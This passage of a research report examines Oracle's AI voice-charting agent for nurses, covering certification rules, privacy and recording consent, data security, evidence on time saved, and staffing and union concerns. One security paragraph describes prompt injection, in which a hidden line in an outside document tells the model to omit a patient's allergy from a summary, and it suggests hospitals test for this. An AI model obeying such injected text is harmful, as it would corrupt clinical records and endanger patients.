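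ONC proposed removing the model cards, arguing that clinicians rarely opened them, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital's purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. That seems right, because a description of training data is useful to the committee that decides whether to buy the tool, not to a nurse on a night shift.

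ONC dropped fewer requirements than it first planned. An article by the law firm Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), describes a proposal to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14. Fred Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule keeps the basic requirements for privacy, security, usability and quality management.

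The effect on Oracle's nursing functions is probably modest. The model card rule may never have applied to voice charting, because turning speech into a pulse value is not a prediction in the ordinary sense. Summaries are closer to predictions, since a model selects what the nurse sees first. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 disclosures in their purchase contracts and to request them again with every model update. This would be particularly useful with Oracle, which has not named the models behind the agent in its releases.

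### Privacy law and consent to recording

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, allows a hospital to use patient information for treatment without asking permission each time. The hospital can share the information with a vendor such as Oracle under a contract that limits how the vendor uses it and requires the vendor to protect it. A recording that identifies a patient gets the same protection as a written note. HIPAA does not require special consent for an AI tool or set a date for deleting audio.

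Using a voice tool can also disclose patient information even if the tool stores nothing. In a shared room, another patient may overhear a nurse dictate a wound assessment or ask about an HIV test. HIPAA permits some overhearing if staff take reasonable precautions, such as lowering their voices. But quiet speech is harder for software to recognize, so typing may still be better for sensitive entries.

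Separate laws govern recording conversations. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, as do the laws of New Jersey, where AtlantiCare is based, and Ohio, where Southwest General is based. Florida and California generally require consent from everyone in a private conversation. BayCare is in Florida, so its nurses would need consent from the patient and any visitor who joins in before using a tool that records bedside conversations.

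Dictation raises fewer problems because the nurse is not recording a conversation. But patients don't know when they are supposed to be silent, and the microphone may record one who interrupts to correct a pain score. With a wake phrase such as "Hey Oracle", which the newer EHR offers, the software could also start recording by accident. Hospitals should tell patients what the microphone does, even where the law does not require it, and should have another way to chart for those who refuse.

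In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, alleging that it had used Abridge's software to record a medical visit without consent. According to the complaint, Saucedo's record falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If that is true, the clinician who completed the note also missed an error about a conversation that had just taken place.

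Saucedo's lawyers estimated that Sharp had recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which would come to $500 million for 100,000 patients, although class actions usually settle for far less. The case concerns a vendor other than Oracle and an ambient tool for doctors, but it gives hospitals a good reason to ask for consent before turning on the microphone and not to let software insert a standard sentence saying the patient agreed.

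### Stored audio and data security

Oracle does not say on its product page or in its August release whether the agent keeps audio, how long it does so, or whether Oracle can use the audio to improve its models. In *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note-taking tool across NHS*, Horton (2026) quotes Sarah Jensen of Barts Health, a group of London hospitals, on how the doctors' version works. She said that clinicians place a phone near the patient to record the conversation, and the hospital's system then strips out talk irrelevant to diagnosis or treatment. Removing this talk from a note does not necessarily delete it from the recording, and nurses in the United States may use a different setup.

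Keeping audio for a short time lets nurses check entries they think are wrong. If a flowsheet shows a pulse of 98 and the nurse is sure of having said 88, the recording can show which number the nurse said. But thieves can steal stored recordings, and lawyers can demand them. A sensible compromise might be to keep dictation for a few days, with access only for investigating errors, and then delete it. According to the complaint in the Sharp case, staff told Saucedo that the vendor would keep the recording for about 30 days.

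Hospitals have reason to ask Oracle about data storage, given its security record. In March 2025 the news site BleepingComputer reported that an intruder had used stolen customer credentials to copy patient data from old Cerner servers that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud. The intrusion began some time after 22 January, and Oracle discovered it around 20 February. Oracle left the affected hospitals to decide whether the law required them to notify patients, and to send the notices themselves. HIPAA makes hospitals responsible for notifying patients, but a hospital can negotiate in advance for more help from its vendor.

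That breach shows that patient data can remain on an old system long after a company has started moving to a new one, so hospitals should ask about backups and test copies of recordings as well as the main storage. The breach did not involve the AI agent, which runs on Oracle's cloud, so it is not evidence that the agent is insecure.

AI also creates a security problem that older record systems did not have. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a language model will read. For example, a document sent from outside the hospital might contain a line telling the model to leave an allergy out of its summary. Mboizi (2026), in *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review*, reports that Oracle says it has defences against prompt injection, corrupted training data and manipulation of sensitive output, but the article gives no test results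 for them. A hospital could test the agent itself by putting a document with a hidden instruction into a fictional patient's chart and asking for a summary.

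## Evidence on time saved and workload

Oracle's published figures for the time its Clinical AI Agent saves are all for doctors. As of early December 2026, neither Oracle nor any hospital appears to have published a measured result for the nursing tool. On its product page, Oracle promises to "give nurses back time for their patients and themselves" but doesn't say how much. Independent researchers have tested similar tools, mostly with doctors and occasionally with nurses.

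### Oracle's figures for doctors

In August 2026, Oracle announced that the agent's note generation had saved doctors in the United States more than 400,000 hours in nearly two years. Oracle (2026) had put the total at more than 200,000 hours in a February release for the British market. Mboizi pointed out that Oracle did not disclose how it calculated the 400,000 hours or whether anyone had verified them. Companies often calculate such totals by multiplying the number of notes by an estimated saving per note. If Oracle did so, any error in the estimate would carry through to the total.

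Oracle also said in the February release that more than 300 organisations used the agent. That works out at no more than about 667 hours per organisation in roughly a year, or 13 hours a week. If the number was still 300 in August, the newer total comes to about 1,333 hours per organisation over nearly two years.

Neither average shows how much time each doctor saves, because Oracle has not said how many doctors use the agent. A saving of 667 hours a year would be 133 hours each in a practice with five doctors, or more than half an hour per working day, but about two and a half hours each in a health system with 260 users.

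The average is probably also far from typical. Southwest General in Ohio generated about 81,800 notes in a year. If the agent saved five minutes per note, as AtlantiCare in New Jersey estimates for its own clinics, that would be about 6,800 hours, ten times the average. If 30 of the 300 customers saved that much, they would account for all 200,000 hours. So either many customers hardly use the agent, or it usually saves much less than five minutes per note.

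Oracle and its customers have also published percentages:

| Users | Reported reduction | How measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors using the agent, March 2025 | Nearly 30% in documentation time per day | Undisclosed |
| Doctors using the agent, February 2026 | About 40% in documentation time per patient | Undisclosed |
| AtlantiCare, March 2026 | 41% in documentation time in outpatient clinics | Undisclosed |
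| AtlantiCare, undated interview | 40 to 50% in documentation time | Same providers before and after |
| Southwest General, April 2026 | 18.6% in documentation time per patient, 14.15% in after-hours work | EHR data from October to December 2024 and the same months of 2025 |

Oracle (2025) first reported a 30% time saving per day, but the 40% reported a year later is per patient, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the agent improved. For example, a doctor might cut documentation from ten minutes per patient to six and use some of the saved time to see 22 patients a day instead of 20. Documentation time per patient would then fall by 40%, but the daily total would fall by only 34%, from 200 minutes to 132.

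AtlantiCare's two figures are compatible. The 50% in the Becker's Hospital Review headline is the top of the range that the chief information officer gave, and the 41% that Oracle reported falls within that range. The interview also gives savings of about five minutes per patient on documentation and nine and a half minutes in the EHR overall. It is odd that a tool for drafting notes saved almost as much time outside documentation as within it. AtlantiCare introduced the agent to all its outpatient providers in the first wave of a wider Oracle programme, so other changes may have contributed.

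Southwest General's result is the best documented. Comparing the same three months of each year avoids seasonal differences, and the baseline ended before the year in which the hospital counted its notes. But Oracle describes the 18.6% figure as time in the EHR in the main text of its release and as documentation time in the footnote. The footnote is probably right, since Oracle explains the method there. Oracle also defines after-hours work there as work between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., which would include a scheduled evening clinic but not a Saturday afternoon spent catching up on notes.

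The footnote does not mention a comparison group, and without one a time saving can be overstated. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review of real-world studies, describes a study of 3,442 doctors. Those who used an AI scribe (software that drafts a note from the conversation) cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, but doctors at the same organisation who did not use it also got faster, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The users' time therefore fell by only 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, more than the others'. A vendor looking at the users alone could have reported a 9% reduction, when only about 4% was associated with the software.

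The same review includes small studies that found reductions in documentation time similar to Oracle's. Nineteen clinicians who used DAX, Microsoft's AI scribe, in most of their visits spent 28.8% less time on documentation per visit, and twelve dermatologists spent 22% less per day. These results make Oracle's figures plausible for keen users in a before-and-after comparison, but such figures are a poor guide to how much time an average doctor saves.

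### Two randomised trials

The strongest evidence comes from two 2025 trials in *NEJM AI*. Both randomized who got the software and when, so the comparison did not depend on which doctors chose to adopt it.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA Health in California to three groups for two months. One group could use DAX, another could use its competitor Nabla, and the third worked as usual. The trial covered about 72,000 patient encounters, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

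Doctors using Nabla reduced their writing time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports savings of 23 seconds per note with Nabla and 5 seconds with DAX. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes a day with Nabla.

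These averages include many notes written without the software, because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved no time in the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds per visit when doctors used it, still far less than AtlantiCare's five minutes. Using Nabla in every visit would not necessarily triple the average saving, since the doctors probably chose the visits where they expected it to help most.

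The effect on well-being was clearer than the effect on time. Doctors using DAX saved almost no writing time but felt less burdened. Relative to the control group, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, and task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 400. Nabla's confidence intervals for both measures just included zero.

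Correcting a draft may be less tiring than remembering a conversation and writing it up. But the doctors also knew which group they were in. The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports that UCLA recruited them through emails and referrals from department leaders. Someone who volunteers for a new tool and gets it may rate the working day more favourably for that reason alone. Lukac and colleagues call for larger trials at several centres to confirm the benefit.

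Afshar and Baumann (2026) reported the other trial in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. It tested Abridge's software in outpatient clinics at the University of Wisconsin. The participants were 48 doctors, 13 physician assistants and five nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe much as doctors do. All 66 eventually got the software, but they started in three randomly assigned waves over 24 weeks, so those still waiting served as the control group.

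Participants used the software for a median of 71% of their notes, far more than at UCLA. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that their documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving was still about 20 minutes.

The reduction in work outside normal hours was less robust. Without the top 3% of observations, it was about 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from zero to about 23 minutes, so it is unclear from the trial whether the software reduced this work.

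Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but the increase did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes. In interviews with ten participants after the trial, nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

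The Wisconsin team also could not control the vendor's updates, so it could not be sure that the software worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. A trial of Oracle's agent would have the same problem.

The most favourable trial result on overtime comes from Providence, a large US health system. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* reports that clinicians in a randomised trial of DAX saved an average of 2.5 hours of after-hours documentation a week. That is about half an hour per working day, nearly three times the Wisconsin estimate. But DAX saved almost no writing time at UCLA, so the benefit seems to depend on both the product and how an organisation uses it.

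A 2026 trial by Webb and colleagues adds little on this point. It compared two AI scribes, DAX and Abridge, in an emergency department, but only 18 clinicians completed both phases. Such a comparison can show which scribe clinicians prefer, but not how much time either saves over typing.

### Larger studies without randomisation

Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. According to the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. The two estimates are close, so the difference may be chance, but clinicians may have spent some of the time they saved on notes doing other work in the EHR. At AtlantiCare, by contrast, the total time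 saved was nearly twice the time saved on documentation.

Rebecca Mishuris, an author of the study, said that such modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. The UCLA trial also suggests this. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses are less exhausted will therefore have to ask them, because time spent in the EHR is a poor measure of exhaustion.

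Burnout results without a control group need particular caution. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. Novelty may explain some of the drop over such a short period. People also often seek help when they are most exhausted, and would feel somewhat better a month later anyway.

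Emergency departments are more like hospital wards than clinics are, because interruptions are frequent and several staff care for each patient. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied a 13-month introduction of DAX at Stanford. Median documentation time during the shift was 2 minutes 45 seconds per visit with the software, 28% less than the 3 minutes 50 seconds without it. But doctors used it in only 11.2% of eligible visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the visits in which it was used. Doctors also used it more often for less urgent patients and for conversations without an interpreter, which probably take less time to document anyway.

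The time saved also depends on what the software replaces. At another emergency department, Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes, who follow the doctor and write the note. For adult patients, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

Pooled estimates of the time saved differ. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimated a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Earlier reviews cited in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* estimated a reduction of 0.72, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The pooled studies differ so much in tools, settings and design that neither average is very informative, and the individual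 randomised trials are a better guide.

Simulations show the largest time savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 69.1% less time on documentation with an AI scribe, but the simulated visits were not significantly shorter overall, partly because the providers had to review and edit the drafts. Documentation time savings in ordinary practice should be much smaller than 69%.

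### Studies of nurses

Studies of nurses are fewer and smaller, and most are about tools that work differently from Oracle's. The most relevant recent one is *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, which observed nurses in German long-term care before and after they got a speech assistant.

*Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on the German study, reports that the nurses' estimates of their documentation time fell by 31 minutes, presumably per shift. Time spent reviewing entries rose from 0.82 to 1.47 minutes, and finding information rose from 3.48 to 4.85 minutes. These increases total about two minutes, so the nurses still saved much more time than they lost if their estimates were right.

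However, people often misjudge how long routine tasks take, and the before-and-after design has the same weakness here as at Southwest General. Review time may have risen only slightly because the software made few mistakes or because the nurses hardly checked its output. The researchers could not link the time saved to any change in the quality of the records, so it is impossible to tell which.

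Unlike hospital patients, long-term care residents stay for months or years, their condition usually changes slowly, and staff do not measure their vital signs every few hours. A long-term care nurse therefore probably enters far fewer values per resident than an American hospital nurse does per patient.

The German researchers also summarise earlier work. Mayer and colleagues found that voice recognition saved up to 6.1 minutes per documentation scenario compared with a keyboard. In a controlled setting, Mairittha and colleagues found that documentation was 15% faster with a smartphone dialogue system than with electronic forms. In a hospital study by Ehrler and colleagues, a mobile bedside application shortened nurses' documentation and gave them more time with patients. That result may be due more to charting at the bedside than to speech.

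A review by Joseph and colleagues found more mixed results. Many of the studies it covered reported less documentation time or smoother work, but a substantial number found no significant effect, often because the speech software fit poorly with the ward's routines or record system. Oracle's agent should have an advantage here because it runs inside the EHR.

Other studies involve nurses but cannot show how much time a ward nurse would save. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a systematic review, lists a 2023 simulation in which Peine and colleagues tested a system for intensive care, but the 60 participants included doctors, medical students and nurses. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* measured the quality of incident reports by nursing supervisors in Singapore, but not how long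 the reports took.

The Taiwanese projects described earlier are closer to what Oracle's agent does. Chen and colleagues designed their handover tool to save time, but nurses edited most of its drafts, which reduces any time saved. Voluntary use of Su and colleagues' voice tool grew, but that doesn't show how much time nurses saved.

### From doctors to nurses

An AI scribe saves a doctor time mainly because it turns a conversation that the doctor and patient would have had anyway into several paragraphs that the doctor would otherwise have typed. But a nurse who dictates a pulse has to say something extra, and doing so replaces only a few keystrokes.

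Checking also takes up a larger share of the time for nurses than for doctors, because a doctor reviews one note per visit, while a nurse may have to check hundreds of separate values in a shift.

Doctors in outpatient clinics often finish their notes at home in the evening, and EHR logs record when they do. A ward nurse usually has to finish charting before leaving, so a nurse's overtime is better measured by how long they stay after the shift ends. Saving 20 minutes earlier in the shift, ten seconds at a time, may not get the nurse home earlier if a patient deteriorates just before the shift ends. The agent would help more if it let nurses chart at the bedside instead of catching up at the end of the shift.

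Nurses could also benefit more than doctors. The nurses at NYU Langone spent 224 minutes of a twelve-hour shift in flowsheets, so a 10% reduction would save 22 minutes, about as much as the clinicians in Wisconsin saved. Nurses may also save time with voice search and summaries, which the trials of note-writing software did not test. But there is no good reason to apply a percentage measured on doctors' notes to flowsheets.

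### When speaking is faster than typing

A simple formula shows when voice charting saves time:

net saving = n(m − v − r) − nek

Here n is the number of entries, and m, v and r are the times in seconds to type, speak and review one entry. The share of entries that are wrong is e, and k is the time in seconds to correct one. The first part of the formula is the time saved if the software makes no mistakes, and the second part is the time spent correcting mistakes.

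Suppose a nurse makes 100 entries, each of which takes eight seconds to type, three to speak and two to review. The nurse saves three seconds per entry, or 300 seconds in all, before corrections. If each correction takes 20 seconds, the result depends on the error rate as follows:

| Share of entries wrong | Time spent on corrections | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 seconds | 300 seconds |
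| 5% | 100 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 10% | 200 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 15% | 300 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 20% | 400 seconds | −100 seconds |

The values are invented because nobody has published real ones for Oracle's agent. They give a break-even error rate of (m − v − r)/k = 3/20, or 15%. At an error rate of 5%, the nurse saves two seconds per entry. Nurses on acute wards made 631 to 875 entries per shift in the 2018 count, so the saving would be 21 to 29 minutes per shift.

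Small changes in the other values matter just as much. If review takes four seconds instead of two, the saving at a 5% error rate disappears. If typing takes 15 seconds, the saving on 100 entries rises from 200 seconds to 900. If the nurse can click the right option in five seconds, voice charting takes 100 seconds longer. Nurses would therefore save the most time by dictating entries that are slow to make by hand and clicking the quick ones. A hospital that required voice for every entry could make charting slower.

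The formula leaves out the time it takes to start the microphone and wait for the draft. If this takes ten seconds per dictation and the nurse makes the 100 entries in 20 dictations, it uses up all 200 seconds. Fewer, longer dictations would reduce this time, but Karim and Uzuner found that errors increase with the number of facts in a dictation.

Speaking can also take less time than v suggests if the nurse does it during another task. *Clinical Barriers to Hands-Free, Eyes-Free Voice Input for Nursing Records*, a field study, describes the hope that nurses could record information during care instead of setting aside time for documentation. A nurse who says "250 millilitres" while emptying the urine bag loses almost no time, so v is close to zero. This works only if the microphone is already on and the nurse does not have to put the bag down to confirm the entry.

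The formula also assumes that the nurse finds and corrects every error. A nurse who skips the review saves 500 seconds on the 100 entries, two and a half times as much as a nurse who corrects every error, but leaves five wrong values in the chart. In a trial that measured only time, skipping the review would look like the better result. A hospital therefore needs to measure errors as well as time, both on wards with the agent and on wards where nurses still type.

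## Staffing and nurses' say over the tool

If Oracle's agent saves a nurse 25 minutes in a twelve-hour shift, the nurse could spend those minutes with patients or leave work on time, or the hospital could assign the nurse another patient. Oracle says in the subheading of its September release, as carried by Targeted News Service, that the three functions "help nurses spend more time delivering care". BayCare hopes for less overtime, while nurses' unions expect hospitals to use the time to cut staffing costs. The outcome depends on managers, who decide how many nurses work a shift.

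### Where the saved time goes

Oracle's promise will come true only if the agent shortens charting and the hospital keeps staffing the same. The nearest thing to evidence from an Oracle customer is a project in AtlantiCare's emergency department. Oracle reports that nurses there spent 6% less active time in the EHR per patient, "enabling them to spend more time" on care, but the figure doesn't show what the nurses did instead. It also isn't a result for voice charting, because the project combined AI agents with redesigned workflows and was well under way by April 2026, months before the general release to nurses.

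The same gap appears at Mount Sinai in New York, where an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before heart procedures. The head of the unit said it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. That is about nine hours a week, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job, but there is no account of how the saved time was used. A Mount Sinai nurse testified to the city council that nurses still had to check Sofiya's work.

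Jamie Brown, president of the union National Nurses United (NNU), told LaborPress that hospital employers will take any opportunity to cut costs and staffing. The tool saves time a few seconds at a time, spread over all the nurses on a shift, which doesn't free any of them to take over a colleague's patients. A manager who adds up the savings could still see an opportunity to cut staff, because 25 minutes for each of 100 nurses comes to almost 42 hours, the equivalent of three and a half nurses. But a nurse with five patients has 144 minutes for each in a twelve-hour shift. With a sixth patient, each would get only about 124 minutes, even after adding the 25 minutes saved.

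No study appears to have compared the number of patients per nurse before and after a hospital introduced voice charting. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of more than 500 US nurses, concludes that AI has so far been mostly an add-on and has left the fundamentals of care largely unchanged. If so, AI has not yet brought the promised bedside time or the feared staffing cuts on a large scale.

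In July 2026, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, laid off 12 utilization review nurses, who read charts and make the case to insurers for covering a patient's care. The nurses had started using software from Datavant after a strike ended in February and thought it was meant to clear the backlog, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026). Their union says the software replaced them. Montefiore denies this and describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. The timing makes the union's account plausible, but these nurses worked on insurance cases, not at the bedside, so the layoffs are weak evidence about how voice charting will affect staffing on wards.

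The two sides also disagree about whether there are enough nurses. Baptist Health, a Florida health system testing a Microsoft tool, cites a predicted shortage of 4.5 million nurses by 2030 in its article *Enhancing patient care with new AI solution for nurses*. That forecast is worldwide, so it is weak evidence of a shortage in Florida. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) call the US shortage a myth and point out that healthcare leads the country's job growth. Job growth alone doesn't refute a shortage, since a sector can hire quickly and still have vacancies. The disagreement matters because a hospital that cannot find nurses has a better excuse for relying on software than one that chooses not to hire them.

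### Staffing software and monitoring

Chart data can affect staffing more directly. At Kaiser Permanente, software analyses what nurses have charted every four to five hours and predicts how many staff the next shift will need, according to the magazine of National Nurses United. Kaiser nurses say it undercounts treatments such as continuous bladder irrigation, which require repeated visits to the room. One San Francisco nurse told the magazine that nurses teach patients from admission but get credit for it only when a discharge is active.

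NNU is a party to the dispute, but the mechanism it describes is real enough to matter for Oracle's agent, and it could raise or lower staffing. If nurses chart sooner because they can do it by voice, the software will have a record of more of their work when it makes its prediction, and the next shift may get more staff. But if managers assume that charting now takes less time and lower the hours they allow per patient, the next shift will get fewer staff.

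Oracle sees linking clinical and staffing data as a selling point. In a profile of Lisa Gulker, Oracle Health's chief nursing officer, published in *Oracle*, Greetham (2026) writes that connecting the two kinds of software lets hospitals match staffing to "near real-time clinical demand". The article doesn't mention the nursing agent, but voice charting would produce the kind of timely, discrete data such a system needs.

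How much this worries nurses depends on whether they can question the result. In *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, by Michael Kennedy and Isobel Cockerell, an intensive care nurse describes new scores that nobody on the unit understood. Nurses could use the old scores to argue that a patient was too sick to share a nurse with another patient, but the new ones "took away our ability to advocate for patients". A hospital could avoid much of this by publishing what goes into the score and letting the nurse in charge of the shift overrule it.

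The evidence for closer monitoring comes from call centres. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), Kaiser nurses who advise patients by phone said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. Twenter's *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (2026) reports that by September, call-time monitoring had become an issue alongside the nurses' contract talks.

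The EHR already logs ward nurses' clicks and keystrokes, as the NYU Langone study showed. A voice agent could add the time of each dictation and how long the nurse took to review it. There is no public evidence that any hospital has used Oracle's agent this way. A hospital needs such a log to find out how a wrong value got into the chart, but it could also use the log to rank nurses by speed. A written rule could let the hospital use the log to trace errors but not to rank nurses.

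### What nurses' organisations want

Brad Goettl is chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, the parent organisation of the American Nurses Association, which is a professional body rather than a union. In a November 2026 interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he worried that companies develop tools without involving nurses and then give them to nurses, whether or not the tools solve a problem nurses have. Some AI companies employ doctors but no nurses, so a new tool may make nursing more burdensome.

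Goettl's example of added work is ambient listening. Nurses are not always good at explaining what they are doing, so hospitals would have to retrain them and nursing schools would have to teach them to "speak everything". In a child's room, the software also has to distinguish the patient from family. Nurses using Oracle's agent dictate on purpose, so it avoids the problem of telling speakers apart, but they still have to put their work into words. Goettl is not against AI in general, and spoke enthusiastically about software that detects sepsis from gradual changes in vital signs.

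The American Nurses Association (2026) took a similar position after nursing leaders met in April. The risks it lists include overreliance on AI, unclear accountability and extra cognitive burden from poorly introduced tools, and it calls for nurse-led guardrails.

National Nurses United (NNU), which has more than 225,000 members, is more hostile. In 2024 it called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in healthcare. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that NNU does not rule out that AI could help its members, but would rather have more nurses and campaigns for a federal law limiting the number of patients per nurse. NNU also objects when electronic records replace conversation between nurses, a reasonable concern about shift summaries.

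The two organisations disagree less about Oracle's agent than their tone suggests. Both want nurses involved before a hospital buys a tool. But Goettl mainly wants better tools, while NNU doubts that tools are the right answer to a heavy workload, so a perfectly accurate voice agent would address most of Goettl's concerns and hardly any of NNU's.

### Surveys of nurses

Surveys find plenty of distrust, though the results depend partly on who paid for them and what they asked. NNU surveyed more than 2,300 nurses, including its own members, in early 2024. Firth reports in *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* that 60% disagreed that they trusted their employer to introduce AI with patient safety as "the first priority". Nurses who distrust their employer in general would also disagree, so the result only partly reflects their views on AI.

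Nurse.org asked about AI in its 2026 State of Nursing Survey and published the results in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*. Only 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe patient care, and 39% were unsure. When asked about choosing and introducing the tools, 40% said they had no meaningful input, 19% believed nurses had a real say, and 41% didn't know. Those who didn't know had probably not been part of the decision themselves.

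AMN Healthcare, which supplies hospitals with temporary staff, found in its *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* that only 28% of nurses were familiar or very familiar with AI in healthcare. Those who were familiar chose their top three concerns from a list. Patient safety was the most common choice, at 45%, and 26% chose job replacement. The list did not include heavier workloads, the fear that unions stress most, so the survey could not measure how many nurses share it.

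The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, surveyed roughly 480 nurses in 2026. Many felt unprepared to handle AI, but majorities complained about understaffing and threats to safety, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026). McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, based on its 2026 survey, lists data security, proof that the tools work in real settings, and clear accountability among the conditions for wider use. McKinsey disputes that training is the main obstacle.

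Managers seem more willing to accept AI documentation. Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), a market research survey of 118 nurse managers, found support for it if it reduces duplicate charting, leaves nurses in control and does not shift legal risk to them. Oracle's agent can't reduce duplicate charting on its own, because the hospital has to remove the duplicate fields.

### Choosing, testing and refusing a tool

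Nurses have the most influence before the hospital signs a contract. A committee that meets afterwards can do little more than arrange the training. Goettl recommends including nurses who specialise in information systems, who know how an alert travels through the EHR, as well as nurses who do the work in question, who know what a nurse is doing when the alert arrives. For voice charting, that means someone from the ward who knows which flowsheet rows nurses use. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he staffed his team with doctors until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first, and believing the nurse if the doctor disagrees.

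The next step is a trial. In *Our top takeaways from Oracle's Health and Life Sciences Summit*, Bergman, Chouinard and Isenhour (2025) pass on their colleague Lori Dunivan's advice to start with one or two nursing workflows, such as patient intake. They work for Optum Advisory, which sells help with such projects, but the advice is sound. A trial is useful only if the hospital is prepared to reject the tool afterwards.

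In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. The sensor, worn on the chest, tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing and alerted nurses to changes. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management before the rollout. The nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. Beebe says management had few clear answers.

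Management had said the BioButton could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe pointed out that the vital signs it measured change late in a stroke, after signs such as slurred speech. The alerts were vague and often unhelpful. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did.

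It is unclear how much the nurses' objections influenced the hospital's decision. The hospital said it based the decision on a comparison with its existing monitors, which it could make because it had run both at once. A trial of Oracle's agent would need a similar comparison with typing.

Frontline nurses led the introduction of an AI care plan at Mercy Health, where time spent on end-of-shift notes fell by 83%, according to McKinsey. There was no comparison hospital where managers led the work, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to nurses leading it.

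Once a tool is in use, nurses need to be able to overrule it. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused an instruction to give fluids to a patient whom software had flagged for sepsis, because her kidneys were failing and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a different treatment. Overruling Oracle's agent should be easier, since the nurse can correct the entry. The right to decline to use the agent may matter more. A nurse whose accent the software handles badly, or whose patient is discussing something private, should be able to type the notes instead without explaining a low usage figure to a manager.

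### Union contracts and state laws

In January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York hospital systems. The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an NNU affiliate, said the contracts that ended the strike included AI safeguards for the first time. Several poorer hospitals in the city had agreed to "model AI language" meant to guarantee patients a real nurse at the bedside, according to NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract*. In November, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital also won AI protections, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) called a first.

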